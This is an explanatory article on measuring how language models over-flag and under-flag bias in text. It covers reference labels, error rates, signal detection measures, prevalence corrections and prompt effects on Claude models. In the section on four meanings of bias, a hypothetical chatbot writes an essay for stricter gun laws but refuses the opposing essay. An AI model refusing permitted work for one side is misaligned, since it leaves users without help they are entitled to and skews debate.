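# How language models over-flag and under-flag bias in text

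## What a model is asked when it judges text for bias

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that have learned from a huge body of writing how to continue and answer text. People now use them to check news articles, encyclopedia sentences, remarks about social groups and other models' answers for bias. Researchers use them to label collections too large for human readers, and some have tested whether they could help Wikipedia's volunteer editors.

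Researchers evaluate a model's bias judgements by comparing them with reference labels, which are the verdicts people gave on the same texts. A model over-flags when it calls a large share of the texts that people labelled neutral "biased". It under-flags when it calls a large share of the texts that people labelled biased "neutral". Whether a model counts as over-flagging or under-flagging therefore depends on who supplied the reference labels and what question they were answering.

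### One judgement, step by step

A prompt is the text a user or program sends to a model, which for a bias judgement contains an instruction and the passage to judge. Ahamed, Wang and Matthews (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Bias Detection on Wikipedia*, tested three Claude models and printed the prompts they used in full. The shortest is an instruction to classify a sentence as biased or neutral and return only that word. Suppose the sentence is "The senator gave a brilliant speech on farm subsidies" and the model returns "biased". A script stores that word beside the sentence and sends the model the next sentence.

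That prompt does not define bias. A longer version from the same experiment lists four principles from Wikipedia's Neutral Point of View (NPOV) policy: avoid judgemental language, avoid wording that hints at how believable a claim is, avoid stereotypes, and attribute opinions to whoever holds them. It also states that even slight violations count as bias. Both versions are zero-shot prompts, meaning they contain instructions but no worked examples. A few-shot prompt adds examples, such as "brilliant scientist" corrected to "scientist".

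Researchers choose those examples in different ways. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024) gave the model ten sentences on the same topic as the target, each with the verdict of Wikipedia's editors. *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling* (Horych, Mandl and colleagues, 2024) picked up to eight sentences that most resembled the target from a pool of 100 human-labelled news sentences, and included a short explanation written by GPT-4 with each. The model reads the examples before it answers, but is not retrained on them.

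Even a detailed prompt leaves out most of what an experienced editor knows. The NPOV policy is about 15,000 words long, and *Beyond Similarity* (2026) broke it down into 119 rules.

Researchers then have to turn the model's reply into data. Some ask for one word, others for a score, and Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked for a reason and the rule that the sentence broke. Models do not always keep to the format. In that experiment, 5,358 of 5,400 attempted judgements produced a usable label. Horych and colleagues had a program search each reply for the label that occurred most often. If it found no label or a tie, they checked the reply by hand and dropped the sentence if it was still unclear. The permitted answers also matter, because a model that may answer only "biased" or "neutral" cannot express doubt.

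A model's training determines how it handles whatever the prompt leaves unspecified. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and in doing so it learns how people use words such as "biased" and "neutral", including where they disagree. Alignment is the further training that makes a pretrained model follow instructions and avoid harmful or partisan output. Fortune (2025) reported, for example, that Anthropic trains its Claude models for what it calls "political even-handedness".

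### Four questions behind one word

The question "Is this biased?" can be about wording. "The mayor finally admitted that the bridge was late" is slanted because "finally admitted" suggests a guilty secret, whereas "said" would be neutral. Horych and colleagues call this lexical bias and limit it to what a reader can find in the words of a single sentence. *Media Bias Detection Across Families of Language Models* (Maab, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from informational bias, the selective presentation of content. A report on a strike that quotes three managers and no strikers may contain no loaded words, and a model that is given one sentence at a time is unlikely to detect the bias.

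Political lean is different from slanted wording. An article that argues in measured language for a higher minimum wage leans left in American terms, while "Heartless thugs robbed a beloved baker" is heavily slanted but not partisan. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection*, asked a model to label political lean as left, right, center or uncertain, with no label for "biased". Chen, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Flip the Bias of News Headlines*, found that emotional words help to identify subjective writing, but that names of people and organisations are better for telling left from right. They also found lean hard to detect without reading at least a couple of sentences.

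A model may also be asked to judge whether a text is prejudiced against a group. "People from that valley cannot be trusted with money" uses plain words and favours no party, yet most readers would object to it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project that trained language models on Polish writing from before 1918, used a word list to pick out 301 passages generated by those models. Five present-day models then scored all the passages for prejudice under one written criterion. The share they called prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%, depending on the model. When the researchers amended the criterion to deal with truncated fragments and ran the scoring again, no model's rate moved by more than 1.7 percentage points. The gap between models was far larger than the effect of that edit, but the rates alone are not enough to determine which models over-flagged.

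The last meaning applies to AI answers, and judging it usually requires comparing two of them. For example, a chatbot might write one user a polished three-paragraph essay in favour of stricter gun laws but refuse to write the opposite essay for another user. The bias lies in the difference between the replies, even if neither contains a slanted word. *Clash of Languages* (2026) therefore used pairs of requests, one for and one against a position, and had a judge model (a language model that grades other models' answers) mark whether only one side got help. The grading covered 12,318 pairs on 14 topics. Anthropic states a similar aim for Claude, that competing viewpoints should get "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis".

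Lin and colleagues also distinguish bias in a text from bias in the system that reads it. A model that calls left-leaning articles "center" more often than it does right-leaning ones is itself biased, whatever the articles contain. Detecting this bias requires comparing the model's judgments with someone else's.

### Where the reference labels come from

Bias labels for encyclopedia text usually come from Wikipedia editors. In *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) collected 423,823 revisions made between 2004 and 2019 in which the editor had cited neutrality as a reason. They filtered out several kinds of revision, including those that changed more than one sentence, fixed spelling or added references. This left about 180,000 pairs of sentences, each showing a sentence before and after the edit. They called this the Wiki Neutrality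 Corpus, though later papers also call it the Wikipedia or Wikimedia Neutrality Corpus.

A sentence in this corpus counts as biased because an editor changed it. That is good evidence that someone experienced objected to the wording, because newcomers made only 15% of the neutrality edits, compared with 34% of Wikipedia edits in general. It is weaker evidence that an outside reader would recognise the sentence as biased. In one pair, the editor replaced "upgraded" with "changed" in a sentence about email accounts. In another, described by Ashkinaze and colleagues, the editor changed a statement that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions to say that it "treats" them, so the supposedly neutral version is more assertive. Pryzant and colleagues sorted a random sample of 500 pairs by hand and judged 5.6% of them to be noise. Of the full sample, 57.7% involved loaded or one-sided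 phrasing ("framing"), 25.0% involved wording that nudges the reader's belief in a claim ("epistemological" bias), and 11.7% rested on assumptions about a group, such as using "his" for any programmer.

The studies differ in what they treat as neutral text. Ashkinaze and colleagues used the editor's rewrites, which often differ from the biased versions by a few words. Ahamed and colleagues used the corpus's separate neutral set, which consists of neighbouring sentences that the editor left alone. These may be neutral, or the editor may have overlooked their bias while fixing the sentence next to them. A false alarm in the first study therefore means that the model flagged a sentence the editor had already corrected, while in the second the flagged sentence may actually be biased. In both cases, the corpus covers only the part of the policy that concerns language, and not whether an article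 gives each viewpoint its due weight.

Newspapers do not publish a log of neutrality edits, so for *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022) hired people to label news sentences. Their dataset, BABE (Bias Annotations By Experts), contains 3,700 sentences on controversial topics from 14 US news platforms. The "experts" were master's students who worked from detailed guidelines, met weekly for the first three weeks to discuss their decisions, and had to be able to justify their labels. Eight of them rated 1,700 of the sentences, and five rated the full set. The majority verdict became the label, so a sentence that five of eight raters called biased has the same label as one that all eight did.

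These trained readers agreed only modestly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance, was 0.39 for the group of eight and 0.40 for the group of five. Untrained crowdworkers scored 0.21 on the same 1,700 sentences. BABE also has a larger share of biased sentences than ordinary news, because its creators deliberately looked for them. About 49% of the full set is labeled biased, whereas Horych and colleagues cite an earlier sample of news articles in which only about 10% of sentences were biased.

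Most labels for political lean trace back to AllSides, an American organisation that rates news outlets on a scale from left to right. AllSides wants its ratings to reflect the average judgement of Americans, and it does not rate accuracy. In its blind surveys, it averages the ratings of people who place themselves at different points on the political scale. It also uses panels. In a method that AllSides (2026) introduced recently, six reviewers, two each from the left, center and right, rate 15 headlines and 7 full articles from an outlet. The Bulwark, the first outlet reviewed this way, moved from Lean Right to Left. A dataset built on the new rating would therefore put The Bulwark's articles on the opposite side from a dataset built on the old one.

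Some datasets copy an outlet's label onto everything it publishes. In the collection that Chen and colleagues built, which later researchers call FlipBias, an article is labeled "right" because it appeared in a right-rated outlet. To check the labels, they asked an American news editor to label headlines from four large outlets. For the left-rated outlets, the editor chose left about 3.4 times as often as right. For the right-rated outlets, he chose right only about 1.9 times as often as left, so roughly a third of the headlines he assigned to a side didn't match the outlet's label. Headlines are limited evidence, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the labels could be trusted. However, the labels are more reliable for an outlet's whole output than for any single article.

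Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, gathered 34,737 articles that AllSides had labelled individually. In 3.11% of them, the article's label differed from its outlet's. Baly and colleagues warn that "center" in their data means a centrist political position, not an absence of bias. Lin and colleagues later tested a model on these same articles with a prompt that defined "center" as having no obvious political leaning. This definition differs slightly from the one behind the labels, so some of what looks like model error may come from the mismatch.

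### Why the standard has to be named

Some disagreement about bias comes from inattention or lack of practice. Pryzant and colleagues showed crowdworkers sentences in which an editor had changed one word for neutrality, and the workers identified that word only 54% of the time. But careful readers also disagree, partly because of their own political views and partly because they want different things from a text. When Ashkinaze and colleagues showed 147 American adults two edits of the same biased sentence, one by a Wikipedia editor and one by GPT-4, they chose GPT-4's as more neutral about 70% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues also recount how Wikipedia editors, arguing among themselves, made 142 rewrites to the 39 facts in the entry on clean coal technology over three years.

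Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, rejects its neutrality standard altogether. *Even Claude finds bias throughout Wikipedia* (Sanger, 2026) presents Claude's critique of Wikipedia articles and argues that the encyclopedia should stop calling its policy neutral. Sanger objects to the rules themselves, particularly those on "undue weight" and "fringe theories", which he thinks favour an establishment position. By his standard, a model that agreed perfectly with Wikipedia's editors would miss bias throughout the encyclopedia.

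Of the 1,700 BABE sentences that both groups labeled, the trained students called 43.88% biased and the crowdworkers called 59.88% biased. A model that flagged exactly the sentences the crowdworkers flagged would make no mistakes when scored against their labels. But a researcher who scored it against the students' labels would report that it over-flags, because it would flag at least 272 sentences that the students had not called biased.

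## Measuring false alarms and misses

Comparing a model's verdict on a text with the reference label gives one of four outcomes. The model can flag a biased text (a true positive), miss a biased text (a false negative), flag a neutral text (a false positive, or false alarm), or leave a neutral text unflagged (a true negative). Almost every measure of over-flagging and under-flagging uses the counts of these four outcomes.

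In a hypothetical example, two models judge the same 1,000 news articles, of which 100 have the reference label "biased" and 900 have the label "neutral".

| | 100 biased articles | 900 neutral articles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A flags | 90 | 270 |
| Model A does not flag | 10 | 630 |
| Model B flags | 50 | 45 |
| Model B does not flag | 50 | 855 |

Recall is the share of biased articles that a model flags, which is 90% for model A (90 of 100) and 50% for model B (50 of 100). The false positive rate is the share of neutral articles that it flags, which is 30% for A (270 of 900) and 5% for B (45 of 900). The flag rate is the share of all articles that it flags, which is 36% for A (360 of 1,000) and 9.5% for B (95 of 1,000). Precision is the share of flagged articles that are biased, which is 25% for A (90 of 360) and 53% for B (50 of 95).

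B's flag rate is very close to the true prevalence of 10%, but only because it wrongly flagged 45 neutral articles while missing half of the biased ones. Someone who saw only the total would not notice these errors.

Misses and false alarms also cancel out in real models. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label 500 tweets for hate speech. One of them, Zephyr, labeled 43.0% of the tweets hateful, exactly matching the share in the reference labels, because it missed 68 hateful tweets (31.6% of them) and flagged 68 harmless ones (23.9%). With the same tweets and instructions, Mistral missed only 5.1% of the hateful tweets but flagged 60.4% of the harmless ones, so it labeled 75.2% of the sample hate speech. These models are far weaker than current ones, so their error rates are a poor guide to what a researcher would get today, but errors can cancel out in a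 model of any strength.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is the most familiar measure but one of the least useful here. It is 72% for A and 90.5% for B, but a program that never flagged anything would score 90%. Accuracy also hides the direction of error. A model that missed 80 of the biased articles and wrongly flagged 20 neutral ones would score 90%, and so would a model that missed 20 and wrongly flagged 80. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of neutral texts correctly left unflagged, doesn't reward never flagging, but it still hides the direction of error. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that two models tested on when to use a software tool had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, although one rarely used the tool even when it should have and the other used it on most examples, including many where it should not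 have.

Precision depends heavily on how common biased text is. Model A would have a precision of 74% on a collection like BABE, where 49% of the sentences are biased. If about 10% of ordinary news is biased, the model's precision there would be only 25%, so a newspaper that chose it for its BABE score would find that three out of four flags were wrong.

### Separating ability from threshold

A model may over-flag because it can't tell biased text from neutral text, or because it can tell them apart but flags text on very little evidence. Signal detection theory can separate these explanations. Psychologists use it to study perception, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that it applies to any area of psychology where someone must distinguish between two types of stimuli.

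The theory treats each text as giving the model some amount of evidence of bias. Biased texts give more on average, but the two groups overlap, so that a graph of the evidence would show two overlapping bell curves. The model flags a text when the evidence exceeds its threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more biased texts and also produces more false alarms. Two numbers describe the model:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

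c = −½ [z(recall) + z(false positive rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1.28 for 90%, about −0.52 for 30% and about −1.64 for 5%. The number d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their spread. It is 0 for a model that cannot tell the groups apart. The number c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means the model tends not to flag, and a negative c means it tends to flag.

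Models A and B have similar d′ values (about 1.81 and 1.64) but very different c values (about −0.38 and 0.82), so they are much closer in ability than they appear from their error counts. With its own d′ and A's threshold, B would have a recall of about 89% and a false positive rate of about 33%, and would be hard to distinguish from A.

Applying the formulas to Kotte's rates gives a d′ of about 1.19 for Zephyr and about 1.37 for Mistral. Mistral was therefore slightly better at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones, even though it reported nearly twice as much hate speech as there was and Zephyr got the total exactly right. Mistral overcounted because its threshold for flagging a tweet was too low, with a c of about −0.95.

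The distinction matters when fixing a model because the threshold seems easier to change than the ability to tell cases apart. Dong and colleagues shifted the threshold in several models by adjusting the models' internal activity, and then by retraining them on their own adjusted answers, which did not significantly change their ability to tell the cases apart. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) measured d′ and c for models' refusals of unsafe requests and found that system prompts changed c more than d′. Neither study tested bias judgements, so they only make it plausible that a model's instructions can change how readily it flags slanted text without improving its ability to distinguish slanted text from neutral text.

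Values of c are also easy to misinterpret because, as Dong and colleagues point out, those calculated from yes-or-no labels depend on the mix of examples in the test. Kotte's rates put Zephyr's c at about 0.12 for hate speech and about 1.24 for offensive language. Zephyr may be more reluctant to call something offensive than to call it hateful, or the offensive tweets may have been milder. This problem affects comparisons of one model across different datasets, but not comparisons of two models on the same texts.

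A model that favours a particular word can also appear to have a high threshold. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models whether using a tool was wise, then reversed the question so that "No" meant using it. In four of the models, most of the apparent reluctance to use the tool came from a tendency to answer "No" whichever way the question was worded. Researchers can check for this in bias judgements by asking both "Is this text biased?" and "Is this text neutral?".

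The formulas also assume that both bell curves have the same spread. They don't work when recall or the false positive rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adding a fraction of a text to each count.

### How costs set the right threshold

Whether a model's threshold is too low depends on what its errors cost. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. If the probability that a text is biased is p, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

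p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

An editor who uses a model to pick out drafts for a second reading may think a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The rule then gives a threshold of 10%, so most of the flagged drafts may well be fine. For a website that publicly labels articles "biased", a false alarm might be four times as bad as a miss, which raises the threshold to 80%. Elkan derives the rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) and gives a similar case from banking, where it can make sense to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

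The choice between two existing models also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Switching from B to A adds 225 false alarms and prevents 40 misses, so A is the better choice only if a miss is at least 5.6 times as harmful as a false alarm.

Applying the rule to a single text requires a trustworthy probability, which a model that returns only "biased" or "neutral" does not provide. Even a good probability depends on the collection it came from. Elkan shows how to adjust it when the share of biased texts changes but biased and neutral texts each look the same as before. For example, if a sentence has an 80% probability of being biased in a collection where half the sentences are biased, its probability is only about 31% in a collection where a tenth are.

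### Correcting the total

Researchers often care less about individual articles than about how much of a collection is biased. If they know a model's recall and false positive rate, they can work backwards from its flag rate. The flags consist of correctly flagged biased texts and wrongly flagged neutral ones:

flag rate = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Collecting the terms that contain prevalence gives

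flag rate = false positive rate + prevalence × (recall − false positive rate)

and therefore

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judge models. For model A it gives (0.36 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.06 / 0.60, or 10%. For model B it gives (0.095 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.045 / 0.45, also 10%. Both estimates are correct even though the models' original totals differed almost fourfold, but the correction does not show which of their flags were wrong.

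Researchers have to estimate the two rates from a sample of human-labelled texts, and small errors in these estimates matter. If a researcher checked model A on 100 neutral articles, chance alone could easily produce a false positive rate of 33% instead of 30%. The corrected prevalence would then be about 5%. An estimate of 37% would make it negative. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) works through a medical case in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, partly because the false positive rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audits film and product recommendations. For one dataset, it estimated one of the rates from three labels, and three of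 the four corrected figures were below zero.

The correction also becomes unstable when recall is close to the false positive rate. With a gap of 60 percentage points, as for model A, a one-point error in the flag rate shifts the prevalence estimate by 1.7 points, but with a gap of 10 points, the same error shifts it by 10. If the two rates are equal, the model flags biased and neutral texts equally often, and its flag rate contains no information about prevalence. This includes a model that flags nothing, because both rates are zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automatic check on customer-service agents that reported no defects in one setting, and concluded that no reweighting could recover the true number.

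Error rates differ by topic, which is probably the most serious problem for bias research. Suppose a researcher measures model A's error rates on general news and uses them to correct its results on immigration coverage, where its false positive rate is 35% instead of 30%. If 10% of that coverage is biased, the model flags 40.5% of it, and the corrected estimate is 17.5%. The researcher would report that immigration coverage is much more slanted than other news, when the model just wrongly flags more of the unbiased coverage on that topic.

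Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this kind of error in comparisons between two models' answers to exam questions. When the judge's error rates differed enough between the two models, correcting both with a single set of rates gave a worse estimate than making no correction. In one of the two school subjects tested, the corrected result favoured the wrong model with high confidence. The remedy is to measure the rates separately for each group being compared, whether topics, political sides or successive versions of a model. This multiplies the number of human labels required, and not every study does it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for instance, used rates from 164 hand-checked pairs of review comments to correct a model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and lists the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation.

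### What agreement can and cannot show

Many studies report how well a model agrees with people, or with another model, using Cohen's kappa. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each flagged texts at random at their own rate. Model A flags 36% of the articles, and 10% are labeled biased in the reference set, so chance agreement is 0.36 × 0.10 + 0.64 × 0.90, or 61.2%. Model A actually agrees with the reference labels on 72% of the articles. This gives a kappa of 0.28, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

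Kappa improves on raw agreement because a program that never flags anything has a kappa of 0. But like accuracy and precision, it changes with prevalence. The following table keeps each model's recall and false positive rate fixed and varies only the share of biased articles.

| Biased articles | Model | Flag rate | Precision | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A | 36% | 25% | 72% | 0.28 |
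| 10% | B | 9.5% | 53% | 90.5% | 0.46 |
| 50% | A | 60% | 75% | 80% | 0.60 |
| 50% | B | 27.5% | 91% | 72.5% | 0.45 |

Model B has a higher kappa than model A when biased articles are rare but a lower one when they are common, even though neither model has changed.

When one label is very common, raters can agree on nearly every text and still have a low kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* discusses this as Cohen's kappa paradox. Krippendorff's alpha, which Spinde and colleagues used for BABE, has the same property. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In four of the studies, where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, the three agreed more than 85% of the time but had an alpha below 0.45.

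Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because the models may share their mistakes. If a third model flagged exactly the same 360 articles as model A, the kappa between them would be 1, but 270 of their shared flags would still be false alarms. In Kotte's results, Mistral flagged 60.4% of the harmless tweets and another model, Qwen, flagged 53.3%, so the two must have raised the same false alarms on at least 13.7% of the harmless tweets.

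Shared mistakes are common in other tasks too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. This limits the value of letting several models vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

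Disagreement between a model and a human label is also hard to interpret. Nakamura and colleagues compared their own labels with those of 13 models and found that all but the oldest model agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other. The models did worse on texts that divided people. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, they matched a given coder on about 89% of texts when the other two coders agreed and about 66% when they did not. The category closest to loaded language, "emotive rhetoric", had the lowest human agreement of the 14, with an alpha of about zero. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a mismatch with a human label should not automatically count as a model error. In studies of bias, some of the counted false alarms will therefore be texts on which careful readers disagree. Researchers can find out how many by having several people label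 each text and calculating error rates separately for the texts on which they all agree.

### How the choice of model changes research findings

Labelling is usually only the first step of a study. A political scientist might have a model label articles from two newspapers and then test whether one paper is more biased than the other. Errors in the labels affect this comparison in two ways.

If the model's error rates are the same for both newspapers, the measured gap in bias between the papers is smaller than the true gap. Suppose 10% of one paper's articles and 20% of the other's are biased. Model A would give a gap of 6 percentage points instead of 10, and model B a gap of 4.5, because the true gap is multiplied by the difference between recall and false positive rate. A real difference can then fail to reach statistical significance. If the error rates differ between the newspapers, the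 model can create a gap where there is none or reverse a real one. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can distort later results if its errors are related to what the researcher is studying.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling texts with language models leads to wrong conclusions. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, covering topics such as political ideology, hate speech and the framing of news. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels, using five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, running the same statistical test once with the human labels and once with a model's. They used the term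 "LLM hacking" for cases where a choice of model or prompt led to a different conclusion from the human labels, whether or not the researcher intended it.

The best model, GPT-4o, led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the worst, a Llama model with one billion parameters, about 50%. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels produced one 26% of the time. Where the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. The overall figures of 31% and 50% weight these two cases equally. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to above 65% for some models on ideology, factuality and framing, the tasks most similar to judging bias.

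Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Where there was a real difference, they could hide it in 98.1% of cases and reverse it in 68.3%. Even when Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models, they could still produce a false difference in about 70% of cases.

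Better labelling reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but did not remove it. On one task, a language model scored 93% on a standard measure that combines precision and recall, yet the risk was 50%. Prompt wording explained very little of the variation in risk after accounting for the task and the language model's performance. This is not strong evidence that prompts are unimportant, because the whole statistical model explained only about 15% of the variation.

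The 31% figure needs context because GPT-4o is several generations old. Nakamura and colleagues tested much newer models, but they measured agreement on labels and did not repeat this kind of test. A conclusion also counted as wrong if a result fell just on the other side of the conventional cutoff for significance, and errors were most likely near that cutoff. Even without a model, a random sample of 1,000 human labels led to a different conclusion from the full set about 20% of the time. But Baumann and colleagues had removed the texts on which human labellers disagreed, so the models were working on relatively clear cases.

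### Using a small human-labelled sample

Researchers can correct a model's results on a collection of texts by having people label a random sample of it. One method is prediction-powered inference, introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). To estimate prevalence, the researcher takes the model's flag rate on the whole collection and adds the human rate in the sample minus the model's rate in the sample. Suppose that model A flags 36% of a very large collection. In a random sample of 200 articles, the model flags 72 (36%) and people label 20 (10%) as biased. The model's rate in the sample is 26 percentage points too high, so the estimate for the whole collection is 36% − 26%, or 10%.

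Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this method doesn't need separate estimates of recall and the false positive rate. Its estimate is also correct on average, however bad the model is, as long as the sample is random. But the estimate can be imprecise. With 200 human labels and no model, the standard error in this example would be about 2.1 percentage points. Using this method to add model A's labels raises it to about 3.3, because A makes so many errors that correcting for them adds more noise than the extra articles remove.

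*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by weighting the model's labels according to how informative they are. With the best weight, the standard error falls to about 2.0 points for model A and 1.9 for model B. The gain over using the human labels alone is small because neither model predicts those labels very well.

Design-based supervised learning, from *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), applies a similar idea to each text, so that researchers can use the corrected values in a later analysis such as a comparison of newspapers. In its simplest form, a text outside the human-labelled sample keeps the model's label, with 1 for biased and 0 for neutral. For a text in the sample, the researcher subtracts the model's label from the human label, divides the result by the text's probability of being sampled, and adds this to the model's label. If people check one article in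 five, an article that the model flagged and a person called neutral gets the value 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.2 = −4. This is a strange score for one article, but it also makes up for similar errors that nobody checked, so the average comes out right. The researcher has to know each text's probability of being sampled, so the method can't be used if someone picks out only the articles that look suspicious without recording how likely each was to be chosen.

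Studies disagree about how much these corrections help. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that both methods generally came closer to the right answer than the expert labels alone, although design-based supervised learning did worse on one misinformation dataset for reasons that remained unclear. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections greatly reduced false differences but raised the rate of missed ones by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply mixing human and model labels. With 1,000 human labels, ignoring the models gave the fewest wrong conclusions on average. The two studies measured different things, since an estimate can be closer to the truth and still too uncertain to count as significant. A researcher who has 1,000 human labels has less reason to add a model's labels than the size of the unlabelled collection would suggest.

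All of these methods correct the model towards the human labels, including any mistakes in them. The same verdicts would therefore lead to a higher estimate of bias if BABE's crowdworkers labelled the sample than if its trained students did. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) partly addresses this by sending a random share of the labelled texts for further review and using the results to make a second correction. This helps when labellers have been careless, but reviewers still have to decide what counts as bias.

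## How the prompt and the text trigger a flag

Rewriting the prompt can greatly change a model's recall and false positive rate on the same texts. Ahamed and colleagues gave three Claude models 400 Wikipedia sentences, 201 labeled "biased" and 199 labeled "neutral", under each of four prompts. The bare prompt contains no rules. The other three successively add brief neutrality rules, then explanations, then examples.

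With the bare prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged only 22 of the 400 sentences. Of those, 15 were biased, so it missed the other 186 biased sentences. With the explained rules, it reached 69% accuracy, the best result in the experiment, with 64 misses and 60 false alarms. Claude 3 Haiku over-flagged. With the brief rules, it caught 94% of the biased sentences but also flagged 164 of the 199 neutral ones. Its precision was 53.5%, compared with about 50% if it had flagged every sentence.

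The published precision and recall are enough to calculate the false positive rates, which then give d′ (how well the model separates the two groups) and c (how much evidence it takes for the model to flag a text).

| Model | Prompt | Recall | False positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Bare | 7.5% | 3.5% | 0.37 | 1.63 |
| | Brief rules | 59.2% | 23.6% | 0.95 | 0.24 |
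| | Explained rules | 68.2% | 30.2% | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| | Rules and examples | 62.7% | 28.6% | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Bare | 43.3% | 17.1% | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| | Brief rules | 75.1% | 45.2% | 0.80 | −0.28 |
| | Explained rules | 68.7% | 37.7% | 0.80 | −0.09 |
| | Rules and examples | 72.1% | 45.2% | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Bare | 60.7% | 44.7% | 0.40 | −0.07 |
| | Brief rules | 94.0% | 82.4% | 0.63 | −1.24 |
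| | Explained rules | 88.6% | 75.9% | 0.50 | −0.95 |
| | Rules and examples | 77.1% | 57.3% | 0.56 | −0.46 |

Haiku 4.5 provides the clearest case of a prompt changing only the threshold for flagging. It flagged 121 sentences with the bare prompt and 241 with the brief rules, but its d′ stayed at about 0.8. Ahamed and colleagues describe this model as the least sensitive to prompt design because its accuracy stayed between 63% and 65.5%. That is true only of its accuracy, since someone using the model to estimate how much of the sample was biased would have got 30% with the bare prompt and 60% with the brief rules.

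Sonnet's threshold moved even further, and it also seems to have become better at telling the sentences apart. If its d′ had stayed at 0.37 and its threshold had moved to the midpoint, its accuracy would have been about 57%. Accuracy rose from 51.75% to 69%, so on these figures about a third of the gain came from the threshold and the rest from better discrimination. The shift in threshold is far too large to be chance, but the size of the improvement in discrimination is uncertain, because the d′ for the bare prompt rests on just 22 flags and could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.8. At the top of that range, moving the threshold alone would have raised accuracy to about 65%.

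The brief rules mostly lowered Claude 3 Haiku's threshold for flagging. The rise in d′ from 0.40 to 0.63 could be due to chance with 400 sentences.

In a collection where a tenth of the sentences were biased, even Sonnet with the explained rules would have a precision of only about 20%.

### Which part of the prompt does it

The three prompts with rules, unlike the bare one, include a line saying that even slight violations count as bias, which is close to a direct instruction to lower the threshold. These three prompts also ask the model to act as an expert Wikipedia editor. Ahamed and colleagues never tested the rules without these additions, so their results cannot show whether the rules themselves caused the extra flags. Running the same prompts without the line about slight violations would help settle this.

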